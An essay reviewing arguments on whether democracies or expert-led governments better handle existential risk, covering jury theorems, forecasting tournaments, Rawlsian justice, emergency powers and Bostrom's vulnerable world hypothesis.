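In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs argued that it can be rational for voters to stay ignorant. If a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better policy is worth $10,000 to her, voting for it is worth a tenth of a cent to her on average. That is far less than the value of an evening she would spend reading about laboratory safety. But if the policy is worth $10,000 to each of 300 million citizens, and she values their gains as much as her own, voting for it is worth $300,000 to her on average. Few people are that altruistic, but Downs's argument applies less to citizens who vote out of concern for their country. An existential risk gives them more reason for concern than most issues do.

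Still, voters seem to know little. The legal scholar Ilya Somin has reviewed decades of research showing that typical voters don't know even basic facts about how their government works and what the candidates propose. Porter and Gibbons infer that voters must know even less about the technical subjects behind existential risks.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks voters are "rationally irrational" as well as ignorant, because a false political belief does almost no harm to the person who holds it. In a town whose largest employer runs a dangerous laboratory, for example, a resident may lose friends if she doubts that it is safe, and her vote will almost certainly not change the result even if she is wrong to trust it. She might check the facts much more carefully before buying a house next to it. Caplan also compared the American public's views on economics with those of economists, and found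 that the public's mistakes often ran in the same direction, so they would not cancel out as random mistakes by millions of voters largely would.

Voters can take shortcuts, such as following a party or a newspaper they trust. A citizen doesn't need to understand virology if she knows which virologists to believe. Porter and Gibbons reply that parties often pander to voters' misconceptions, and that finding a reliable source takes much of the effort the shortcut was meant to save. They add that elections rarely offer a choice about existential risk, so even a well-informed voter may have no way to act on what she knows.

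Much of this research tests people who had no particular reason to prepare, so it is weaker evidence of how well they could judge with time, good information and a real decision to make. It is therefore stronger evidence against holding a referendum after a month-long campaign of slogans than against involving citizens at all.

### When many heads are better than one

Some philosophers defend democracy by arguing that a crowd can be right more often than its members. The best-known argument uses the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group faces a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, everyone votes independently, and each person has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more reliable, and in a large enough group the majority is almost certain to be right.

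If 101 voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 such voters, that rises to about 99.9 per cent. But if each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters makes the majority even less likely to be right. So if Caplan is right that voters make systematic errors, Condorcet's jury theorem becomes an argument against majority rule on the questions where they make them.

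A small expert panel can be right more often than a fairly large crowd. Eleven independent experts who are each right 70 per cent of the time give a correct majority about 92 per cent of the time, which is better than the 101 voters but worse than the 1,001. We therefore can't decide from the theorem alone whether to ask the experts or the public, because the answer depends on how competent each group is, how large it is, and how independent its members' errors are.

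Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak to one another can still make related mistakes, because they rely on the same evidence or share the same assumptions. If they have all read the same misleading report, for example, a secret ballot won't make their errors independent.

Suppose the public evidence about a new technology is sound two times in three and misleading one time in three. Each voter has a 65 per cent chance of being right when the evidence is sound and a 35 per cent chance when it is misleading, which makes each voter right 55 per cent of the time overall. A majority of 101 voters is right only about 67 per cent of the time, because it is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading. Adding another hundred million voters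 would barely change that figure, because a large vote can correct individual mistakes but not those caused by misleading evidence that the voters share.

Most of what the public knows about emerging technologies may come from a few companies and laboratories, so many people may make the same mistakes. Experts can also share mistakes. If eleven virologists trained in the same methods all rely on one faulty model, their combined judgment may be little better than that of one virologist.

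Schmidt and Barrett consider an argument for democracy based on the limits of expertise. The long-term future may be so hard to predict that experts are hardly better at it than anyone else, in which case society might do better to rely on diverse crowds. This argument works only if ordinary people do at least slightly better than chance, because a majority vote is no more accurate than a single guess if everyone is guessing at random. It is hard to show that people do better than chance on questions nobody has ever seen answered.

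### Diversity against ability

Another argument concerns people who solve a problem together instead of voting. In 2004 the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page published a theorem often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". According to the theorem, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group will outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has made the theorem central to her case for democracy.

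An example adapted from the mathematician Álvaro Romaniega shows how the theorem works. There are four laboratory designs, ranked from A (worst) to D (best). Ana can improve A to B and C to D. Ben can only improve B to C, and Carla can only improve A to B. Starting from a random design, Ana does best on average. But a team of copies of Ana that started from A would get stuck at B. If Ben joined, Ana could take the design from A to B, Ben from B to C, and Ana from C to D.

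The theorem assumes a very large pool containing many copies of each person. The best performers are then all copies of Ana, while a large enough random group almost certainly includes Ana, Ben and Carla. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, argues that this rigs the comparison. The "diverse" group wins because it contains someone with the right ability at each point where the others get stuck. Ben and Carla are also a diverse team, but without Ana they can never get past C. Under assumptions he considers more realistic, including that there are no copies, Romaniega derives the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity. The mathematician Abigail Thompson had criticised the original theorem in 2014. Her critics focused mainly on what she said about Hong and Page's computer simulations, and Landemore kept using the theorem.

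Two of the theorem's other assumptions fit public decisions badly. The first is that nobody ever makes a design worse, whereas in politics a persuasive speaker can lead a group away from a good answer. The second is that everyone ranks the designs in the same order. Dahl's argument against guardians depends on people disagreeing about values, so a democrat can't easily apply both that argument and the theorem to the same decision. The theorem applies best to shared technical problems, where the case for experts is also strongest.

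People with different knowledge can still notice risks that others miss. A panel of virologists reviewing a laboratory might benefit from an engineer who knows how ventilation systems fail, or a cleaner who knows which doors staff leave open. This is a reason to choose advisers from a wide range of backgrounds, but it doesn't show that an electorate of millions would judge the laboratory better than the panel. Schmidt and Barrett note that both theorems require everyone to be competent enough before diversity helps.

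### Whether experts meet the standard

Even if voters judge these risks poorly, the case for guardianship requires experts who judge them better. In 1985, Dahl doubted that experts would. He cited a review by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who found that expertise was of little benefit in predicting the future and could not find a study showing an important advantage. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 political experts and found that many did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that current trends would continue. In later forecasting contests, he found that a small group, whom he called superforecasters, were consistently more accurate than others.

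In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists together for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants estimated the chance of various catastrophes and spent months trying to change one another's minds, but the debate did little to bring the two groups closer. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

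It is unclear whether to believe the specialists or the superforecasters. People who think extinction is likely are more inclined to make a career of studying it, which could bias specialists' estimates upwards. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions that were settled within a year or so, for which it is often right to assume that little will change. That habit could mislead them about a technology that changes quickly.

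In 2023 the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI debate 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The two groups ended almost as far apart as they started. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was then 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics.

A 2025 review compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with events. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is some evidence that specialists judge the speed of AI progress better. It is weaker evidence about who judges extinction risk better, because an AI can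 become very good at mathematics without anyone losing control of it.

The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has regularly surveyed several hundred specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public, since 2025. In the first rounds, specialists and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, specialists tended to expect faster progress. The questions mainly cover AI's abilities and its effects on society, so the results can't yet show whether specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk have moved closer together.

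These disagreements create a practical problem for guardianship, since a government would have to decide which experts to believe before putting them in charge. They matter less for deciding whether to take precautions. A 1 per cent chance of extinction this century would mean 80 million deaths on average in a population of eight billion, so even the superforecasters' estimate would justify a large effort to reduce the risk. The difference between 6 per cent and 1 per cent matters more when precautions have serious drawbacks, such as delaying a valuable medicine by decades.

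The philosopher David Estlund adds a moral objection to rule by experts. He argues that even if some people are wiser than others, those who lose their vote can reject such rule unless it is beyond reasonable doubt who the wiser people are. Nobody can yet identify the wiser judges of existential risk with that much certainty.

### Who defines the danger

Experts also influence the outcome by choosing what to count as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a narrow set of values has dominated the study of existential risk. Both worked in the field when they released the first version (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

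Cremer and Kemp call the dominant view the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it largely to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It combines three beliefs: that people should explore radically enhanced forms of life, that more happy lives make the world better, and that effects on the distant future can matter most. Under one of Bostrom's definitions, permanently failing to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe. A society that lived in peace and equality for a billion years without much new technology would then belong in the same category as one destroyed by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes total utilitarianism. They also point out that most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco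 Bay Area, and that the field receives a great deal of money from billionaires.

Ord suggests that people should first make themselves safe and then reflect together on humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp object that people need some idea of that potential before they can tell what threatens it. They propose studying the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of what would make a future good, and putting policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies. They also worry that extreme measures against existential risk could themselves be dangerous.

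One reply is that an unpopular view can be true. Cremer and Kemp accept this, and say only that relying on one unrepresentative view is risky when people are so uncertain about morality. A stronger reply is that most work on existential risk doesn't depend on the contested values. A pandemic that could kill everyone would also kill people alive today, and Schmidt and Barrett suggest that governments could justify preventing it to citizens on that ground alone. Cremer and Kemp concede that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction. Their objection is therefore strongest where researchers ask the public to accept serious sacrifices or dangers now for an enormous future population.

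Their remedy has weaknesses too. They say that democratic procedures have the best chance of finding the right answer, but they base this on Hong and Page, so Romaniega's criticism applies to them as well. They also admit that researchers know little about what most people want from the distant future. If an assembly turned out to favour Bostrom's vision, the charge of unrepresentativeness would be much weaker.

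Besides the theorem, they appeal to voters' self-interest and cite polls in which the public showed little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change. They also note that many commentators think the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If so, giving citizens more influence might lower the risk from some new technologies even if they understood the science badly. But it could also mean losing useful technologies, including some that protect people from other dangers.

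### The records of democracies and autocracies

The best-known evidence on which governments handle disasters better concerns famine. The economist Amartya Sen argued that famines don't happen in functioning democracies, because newspapers report hunger and governments that face elections have to respond. In China between 1958 and 1961, officials exaggerated harvests to please their superiors, the kind of distorted information Dahl warned about. The state took grain that villages needed, and tens of millions of people died. The political scientist Olivier Rubin has disputed Sen's claim, and food crises did kill people under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, though far fewer than died in China.

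Cremer and Kemp add that democracies have been much less successful against ordinary malnutrition than against famine. This fits Sen's explanation, since chronic hunger usually doesn't make headlines the way famine does. Voters may see even less of an existential risk until it is too late.

The evidence from Covid-19 is more mixed. Porter and Gibbons call democracies' response ineffective, and think that most democracies and most autocracies would have been terribly unprepared for a much deadlier virus. But some democracies, such as Taiwan and New Zealand, kept deaths very low in the first two years, while the United States and Britain suffered heavily. China also kept reported deaths low for a long time, but its police had reprimanded a doctor who warned colleagues about the virus early on. When the government suddenly dropped its controls in December 2022, a huge wave of infections followed.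 Autocracies can also hide deaths more easily, which makes the comparison harder.

Some researchers think democracies do better on climate change. But the political scientist Stefan Wurster, whom Porter and Gibbons cite, finds that democracies have an advantage at most on environmental problems that are local or technically easy to solve. A city that cleans up its own river enjoys the result, while a country that cuts its emissions shares the benefit with the whole world. Preventing an existential catastrophe is more like cutting emissions. The positive correlation between democracy and concern for future generations, mentioned earlier, is more encouraging, but it comes from a single index.

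Porter and Gibbons point out that many scholars credit democracies' peace and prosperity more to liberal institutions, such as courts and secure individual rights, than to elections. Countries with such institutions usually hold elections too, so the effects are hard to separate. If courts and a free press were the main causes of peace and prosperity, a country could in principle keep both and give experts more power. But a free press warns governments most effectively when governments have to worry about what readers think, and elections are a large part of the reason they do.

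Famines and epidemics are only indirect evidence about extinction, since they leave survivors who can punish governments and learn from mistakes. Existing autocracies also differ from the systems that Porter and Gibbons want to leave open, which would protect individual liberties without giving everyone an equal vote. The comparison gives us good reason not to trust a dictator with humanity's survival, but we can't infer from it how well a liberal government run by experts would do.

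## Whether high stakes can justify less democracy

No liberal country has yet replaced equal votes with rule by experts, so nobody knows how well such a system would handle existential risk. Porter and Gibbons think this ignorance should change what we count as just, because people have some reason not to declare an untried system unjust if it might protect humanity better than democracy does. Other writers go further, some holding that a large enough danger overrides democratic procedure and some that a government can legitimately use authoritarian power in an emergency.

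### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls looked for fair principles by imagining how people would choose the basic rules of their society if they did not know their own place in it. Behind this "veil of ignorance", they don't know their own wealth, talents or religion, but they do know general facts about economics, psychology and politics. Rawls thought that whatever they agreed on would be fair because nobody could choose rules to favour themselves. He called this imaginary situation the original position and the people in it the parties.

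The parties don't know which generation they belong to either, so they have to choose principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Rawls used this idea mainly to work out how much each generation should save for the next, and he never discussed existential risk.

He concluded that the parties would choose two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties, including freedom of conscience, freedom of speech and an equal say in politics. The second allows inequalities of wealth and position only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the worst-off people benefit. Porter and Gibbons would remove only the equal say. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

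1. The parties would care greatly about reducing existential risk.
2. It is doubtful whether democracy always minimises that risk.
3. Some liberal system without equal votes might do better, and nobody can find out which without trying.
4. Making an equal say a requirement of justice would rule out all such systems in advance.
5. So the parties have some reason not to make it a requirement.

Porter and Gibbons use Rawls's own theory to support the first premise. Rawls accepted that a society must meet people's basic needs before liberties are of much use to them, and an existential catastrophe would stop it from meeting those needs. No generation would want its ancestors to have gambled with its existence. The parties would also worry about a catastrophe in their own lifetimes, even if the risk this century were only a tenth of Ord's estimate of 1 in 6. The non-identity problem doesn't arise,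 because the parties represent a generation that actually exists, though they don't know which one.

The second premise rests on the evidence about voters' ignorance, irrationality and short time horizons, but it is weaker than that evidence might suggest. Porter and Gibbons don't claim that democracy handles existential risk worse than the alternatives, or that they know of a better system. They compare the parties to a gambler who must bet on several races before he has seen most of the horses. He has seen one colt hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses could be in even worse shape, but he would be unwise to bet on the colt in every race.

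Porter and Gibbons call their alternative *political experimentalism*. It would let societies try systems such as epistocracy, which gives more power to better-informed citizens, or lottocracy, in which randomly chosen citizens make the laws. They leave open how large the experiments should be, how long they should last and how to judge whether they have succeeded.

They also limit the conclusion. The parties have a significant reason to drop the requirement, but other considerations might outweigh it. Every other liberty stays in place, so a dictatorship that banned opposition newspapers would still be unjust. Anyone who received less political power would also have to benefit from the arrangement, which is the test Rawls set for unequal liberty.

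Rawls took a similar view of economics. He thought the choice between private ownership and socialism depended on a country's history and circumstances, so a theory of justice could not settle it in advance. Porter and Gibbons ask why political systems should be different. One answer is that Rawls thought an equal say in politics was valuable apart from its results, and never said that about markets. Porter and Gibbons believe his arguments for valuing it this way fail, but don't try to refute them.

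### How much the argument proves

The second premise depends heavily on the word "always". Hardly any requirement of justice could always minimise existential risk. It is doubtful that free speech does, for instance, since somebody could publish the recipe for a deadly virus. By the same reasoning, the parties would have some reason not to guarantee free speech. Porter and Gibbons accept that their argument might extend to other liberties. That is consistent, but it suggests that "some reason" is easy to find. The important questions are how strong the reason is and what reasons oppose it.

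Rawls's main objection to unequal voting was that it could damage self-respect, a person's sense that her life and plans are worth something. He thought that people in a just society would get much of their self-respect from having the same public standing as everyone else. Suppose a woman gets one vote and her neighbour gets three because of their exam results. She may well feel that the state has certified her as inferior.

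Porter and Gibbons deny that unequal power implies unequal moral worth, though they don't try to weigh self-respect against existential risk. Rawls thought it could be just for courts to strike down laws, a power ordinary citizens lack, and few people find this humiliating. The comparison works less well for an exam for voters, which ranks the citizens themselves, whereas a judge's extra power belongs to an office. A lottery doesn't rank citizens, because each has the same chance of selection. The objection from self-respect is therefore serious for epistocracy but fairly weak for lottocracy.

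Another objection is that Rawls already left room to deal with the problem. After the original position comes a constitutional stage, at which delegates write a constitution that fits the two principles. They may restrain majorities with a bill of rights, judicial review or supermajority rules. For example, they could require a two-thirds vote in parliament before anyone ran a dangerous experiment, and every citizen would keep an equal vote. Porter and Gibbons reply that the delegates would have only a narrow range of options, and that most democracies do next to nothing about existential risk even though their constitutions differ widely. But the people who wrote those constitutions were mostly not thinking about existential risk, so what these democracies have done is poor evidence of what a constitution designed to address it could achieve.

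They are also sceptical of the reforms meant to protect future generations. They warn that without better-informed voters, a country might end up with "ignorant and irrational long-termism". Of these reforms, they prefer chambers chosen by lot, whose members would hear experts and have time to deliberate, but they suspect that a chamber that screened out the least informed citizens might do even better.

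A reformed democracy can be what justice requires even if an unequal system might make better decisions. The fairer question is whether an unequal system would outperform the best reformed democracy by enough to make up for the lost equality, and nobody has the evidence to answer it. Democracies can collect some of that evidence without changing who votes. For example, a parliament could let a carefully selected panel license laboratories for ten years, compare the results with those of other countries, and take the power back if the panel did badly.

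Taking power back is much harder once votes are unequal, because the people who gain power from an experiment also help to decide whether it has failed. Porter and Gibbons do not discuss this danger. Schmidt and Barrett observe that people who benefit from unjust inequalities of power tend to shape institutions to serve their own short-term interests. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, who describe a vicious cycle in which a small elite profits from the economy, uses the money to capture politics, and then rigs the economy further.

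Porter and Gibbons's definition of existential catastrophe includes inescapable tyranny, so the risk of an epistocracy becoming one counts directly against their proposal. Suppose the existential risk this century is 16 per cent under democracy, and an epistocracy would cut it to 14 per cent. If the epistocracy also had an independent 3 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the total risk would be about 16.6 per cent, which is higher than under democracy. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fairly small chance of permanent tyranny, here anything above about 2.3 per cent, can outweigh a modest gain in competence.

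A cautious society could limit the experiment to one city or one area of policy, and end it after a fixed time unless citizens renewed it by an equal vote. This would be much safer but less informative. Twenty years of lottocracy in one city would show something about how well it manages roads and schools, but very little about whether it prevents human extinction. Extinction would be unlikely in those twenty years anyway, so researchers would still have only indirect evidence.

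### Whether the stakes can override the procedure

According to Schmidt and Barrett, the philosopher John Halstead argued in 2017 that nearly all major theories of democracy are committed to what he calls *high-stakes instrumentalism*. This is the view that if every available procedure of one kind would lead to an extremely serious error, and procedures of another kind would not, we should use the second kind even if it is less democratic.

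The main reason to think high stakes can justify less democracy is the tyranny of the majority. If a majority votes to strip a religious minority of basic rights, most theorists want a court to stop it, even though the judges are unelected. Even philosophers who value democratic procedure for its own sake, such as Joshua Cohen and Thomas Christiano, make exceptions for the most basic demands of justice. If protecting a minority's rights can justify an undemocratic procedure, preventing human extinction presumably can too.

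The principle is plausible but hard to apply to risks. It concerns procedures that would lead to a terrible error, whereas existential risks are usually matters of probability. Suppose voters would choose a policy with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, and experts would choose one with a 1 per cent chance. Either policy would probably avoid catastrophe, though neither is safe. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, can compare the policies by multiplying each probability by the size of the loss. Theorists who reject this method have no agreed way to decide when a difference in probability is large enough to justify denying people a vote.

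There may also be a less drastic way to avoid the error. For example, a law could reserve a fund for preventing pandemics and let citizens decide how to spend it. If that worked about as well as handing the whole budget to a committee of virologists, the high stakes would not justify using the committee.

Schmidt and Barrett consider a more general version, the *stakes-sensitivity argument*, which they adapt from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. On this argument, when the stakes are very high, consequences largely outweigh other considerations, including justice and legitimacy. The stakes are very high whenever a choice of institutions significantly affects the long-term future, so consequences should largely settle such choices.

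The claim about the stakes depends on the number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill estimate the expected number at about 100 trillion even if humanity never leaves Earth, or roughly 10,000 for each person alive today. Schmidt and Barrett advise treating such figures with great caution. If the risk of extinction stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity would last only about six more centuries on average, and preventing one catastrophe would add hundreds of years rather than millions. The larger estimates assume that the risk will become very low once humanity gets through a dangerous period.

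The 100 trillion also add little or nothing to the stakes if, as some philosophers think, it is not bad when happy people never come to exist. Other philosophers worry about relying on tiny probabilities of enormous gains. If we multiply the number of lives by the probability of saving them, a one in a trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives is worth as much as saving 1,000 people for certain, and so is better than saving 100. Many find this conclusion fanatical. Schmidt and Barrett think the problem is less severe for governments than for individual donors, because governments have a much better chance of making a difference.

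People alive today also have good reasons to prevent extinction. Schmidt and Barrett cite research by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley suggesting that most measures proposed against catastrophic risks would pass the cost-benefit tests that rich countries already use, even without counting future generations. The argument for overruling voters is therefore most needed when a measure would benefit only people in the far future, and philosophers disagree most about those cases.

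Even if we should choose how much democracy to have by its consequences, it doesn't follow that we should have less. Schmidt and Barrett expect concern for the long term to strengthen the case for democracy on balance, partly because free societies seem less likely to lock in bad values and better at correcting them. Also, almost any constitution affects the long-term future, so an exception to democracy for high stakes could cover nearly every important political decision and become the rule.

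### Emergencies and legitimate power

Most countries' emergency laws already contain a narrower exception. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, the political theorist Ross Mittiga (2021) uses such laws to argue that authoritarian power can sometimes be legitimate. He writes about climate change, but Schmidt and Barrett note that others could extend his argument to anything that threatens the long-term future.

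Mittiga distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. A government has *foundational legitimacy* if it can keep its citizens safe and seems able to go on doing so. It has *contingent legitimacy* if it uses its power in ways that citizens can accept, which today usually means respecting elections and individual rights. These standards change over time. In the seventeenth century, for example, Robert Filmer held that kings were legitimate because they inherited their authority from Adam.

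In normal times a government can meet both demands. When they conflict, Mittiga puts safety first, because people have to survive before they can live well. During the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's imprisonment in court. During the Covid-19 pandemic, democracies postponed elections and banned public meetings. Many people accepted these measures without concluding that their government had lost its right to rule.

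Mittiga argues that such powers must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of ending the danger, and reach no further than the danger requires. A government also can't invoke them against a threat it is creating. In October 2019 Chile's government sent militarised police against students protesting a rise in metro fares, then used the larger protests that followed to justify martial law and curfews. He considers this illegitimate because the government was the main source of the danger and could have calmed the situation peacefully.

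If climate change met these conditions, a government might censor climate denial, bar people with close ties to polluting industries from public office, or set up a body that could overturn a referendum against a carbon tax. Mittiga presents the argument as a warning to act early, so that nobody has a good reason to use such powers. He also says that climate action alone could not make a fully authoritarian government like China's legitimate.

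Schmidt and Barrett doubt that a government can become legitimate by doing enough good. Many theorists agree that a government can lose its right to rule by acting very badly, but few think it can gain that right through good results. Similarly, a burglar who puts out a kitchen fire helps the family but still has no right to be in their house.

Brinkmann (2025), reviewing Mittiga's later book *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, questions whether the two kinds of legitimacy can be separated. Every society tolerates some crime and disorder, and how much it should tolerate is a political question for its citizens. The same is true of larger dangers. If a laboratory's experiment has a one in a million chance of killing everyone, somebody has to decide whether that is a threat to public safety or a risk worth taking, and people who disagree about this disagree about what is acceptable.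 Mittiga can't put safety before acceptability if nobody can say what counts as safe without first deciding what is acceptable.

Brinkmann adds that a government can unfairly lose foundational legitimacy because of what others do. Bangladesh may be unable to protect its people from climate change, which other countries largely caused, and on Mittiga's account this seems to make its government illegitimate. An existential risk would make the problem worse. If a company in one country built a technology that could kill everyone, no other government could fully protect its citizens, so nearly every government would lose its legitimacy.

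The most practical objection, from Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace, is that emergency powers are for dangers that are sudden and temporary. They regard climate change as urgent and dangerous but neither sudden nor temporary, so they think legislatures have time to pass ordinary laws. Mittiga replies in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (2025) with a hypothetical case in which scientists discover an asteroid that will probably hit Earth by the end of the century. Countries could prevent the disaster only by starting immediately and keeping up the effort for decades. He thinks this would plainly be an emergency, though not a temporary one.

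Mittiga is right about the word. But the example shows that governments should act at once, and a parliament with seventy years' warning could vote for a large asteroid programme next month. He would need to show that parliaments would refuse, and that rulers with emergency powers would do better. He concedes that researchers have not found either democratic or authoritarian governments to be clearly better at climate policy.

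Some of Mittiga's critics think the cure for political failure is more democracy, and ZNetwork's *Eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* argues this directly. Mittiga took a similar position in 2025, calling for mass protest and for citizens' climate assemblies with legal authority, ideally chosen by lot. He denies that he or anyone else claims authoritarian governments have done better on climate. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), Lazar and Wallace insist that support for eco-authoritarianism is real and not a straw man.

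Emergency powers suit existential risks from technology even less well than they suit climate change. Wars and epidemics end, but people can't unlearn how to make a dangerous virus. Mittiga himself notes that the threat of terrorism has kept the United States in a continuous state of emergency since 2001. Schmidt and Barrett think a perpetual emergency should alarm anyone who cares about the long-term future, because it gives rulers the means to entrench themselves.

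A writer in New Humanist worries that fear of superintelligence could lead democracies down this path. In YouGov's polls, the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023. The writer argues that any resulting law should be open to public debate, limited in scope and reversible, and credits the European Union's AI Act with meeting many such standards, but notes that it has periodic reviews rather than firm expiry dates. An expiry date would force legislators to make the case for a law again, but they might not examine that case properly, since legislatures can renew emergency laws year after year out of habit.

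### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes a danger that might be permanent. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one so far through luck.

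Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could have tried to ban nuclear physics, but students would have guessed why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. They could have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden them. Sooner or later somebody would have destroyed a city, and others would have followed.

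The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- **Weak preventive policing:** states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- **Weak global governance:** countries have no reliable way to solve shared problems when their vital security interests are involved.
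- **Diverse motives:** many people and states act out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom concentrates on changing the first two. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 800 such people in the world, and even very good police might miss a few. With the easy bomb, those few could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Stopping nearly all of them would require something like constant surveillance of everyone. Bostrom adds that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention, since there would be no time to build it afterwards. Policing at home wouldn't help against a dangerous arms race between states. That would require global governance, which could mean a world government, one dominant power, or a very strong system of cooperation.

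Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In a discussion of the post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, one commenter stresses that Bostrom's case for surveillance is conditional, quoting his statement that its strength is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bostrom also suggests milder precautions against particular dangers. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a machine for making it.

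Strictly speaking, Bostrom's argument is against privacy and national independence, not against citizens having an equal say. Citizens could vote for surveillance, and a world government could hold elections. He expects that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the repeated destruction of whole regions, and he is probably right.

Voters would have to agree to constant surveillance of everyone before they had seen the danger. If the danger were an easily built bomb, the government couldn't even explain its reasons, because the explanation would teach people how to build one. The surveillance would also cover journalists and opposition politicians, so elections might not remain free for long.

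### Response risk and the risk of permanent tyranny

Cremer and Kemp use the term *response risk* for the danger that measures against a catastrophe will do serious harm. They think existential risk researchers have neglected this danger. One of their main examples is Bostrom's proposal, which describes a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear and that he ironically calls the "freedom tag". Officials helped by AI would monitor the recordings and could send police or drones to stop a suspect. Cremer and Kemp fear that a would-be dictator could use both the technology and the justification for it.

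The term "Stomp Reflex" refers to governments responding to a threat by expanding their own power. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions underpinned much of the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. The threat of nuclear war had earlier helped justify extreme secrecy and the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. In Weimar Germany, repeated use of emergency powers helped make Nazi rule possible.

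Cremer and Kemp also cite a study which found that natural disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is suggestive, but these countries may differ in other ways that make disasters deadlier, such as having weaker local government. Cremer and Kemp add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. This is a reasonable point about existing programmes, but a weaker objection to Bostrom's argument, because he imagines a far more thorough system and a far more destructive weapon.

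Cremer and Kemp's best argument is that the armed forces, powerful states and large technology companies that create many of the most dangerous technologies would also control the surveillance. Watching every citizen would not restrain a defence ministry that was developing a new weapon. Cremer and Kemp would rather stop some dangerous technologies from being developed, and they see the need for ordinary citizens' approval as a safeguard against drastic measures.

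If the response went badly enough, the damage could be permanent. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Bryan Caplan argued that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century ended largely because their leaders died, and that Stalin's and Mao's successors relaxed their predecessors' rule. Free countries abroad also helped by showing people that they could live better. Caplan feared that technology and politics could remove both safeguards. Life extension could keep a dictator in office for centuries, better surveillance could expose any plot against him, and a world government would leave no free countries to compare with his own.

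Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at only 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. These are one economist's guesses, but they show how directly his worry conflicts with Bostrom's remedy. By Caplan's numbers, uniting the world under one government would add about 25 percentage points to the risk of a very long tyranny, so it would be worth doing only if it prevented something at least as likely and at least as bad.

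Bostrom sets a fairly low threshold for the disasters he wants to prevent. He counts civilisation as devastated if 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Either would be the worst event in recorded history, but humanity could probably recover from it, whereas a permanent tyranny would by definition last. Someone who cares mainly about existential risk could therefore accept that the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense and still reject world government as the greater danger. This argument would be different for a technology that threatened extinction.

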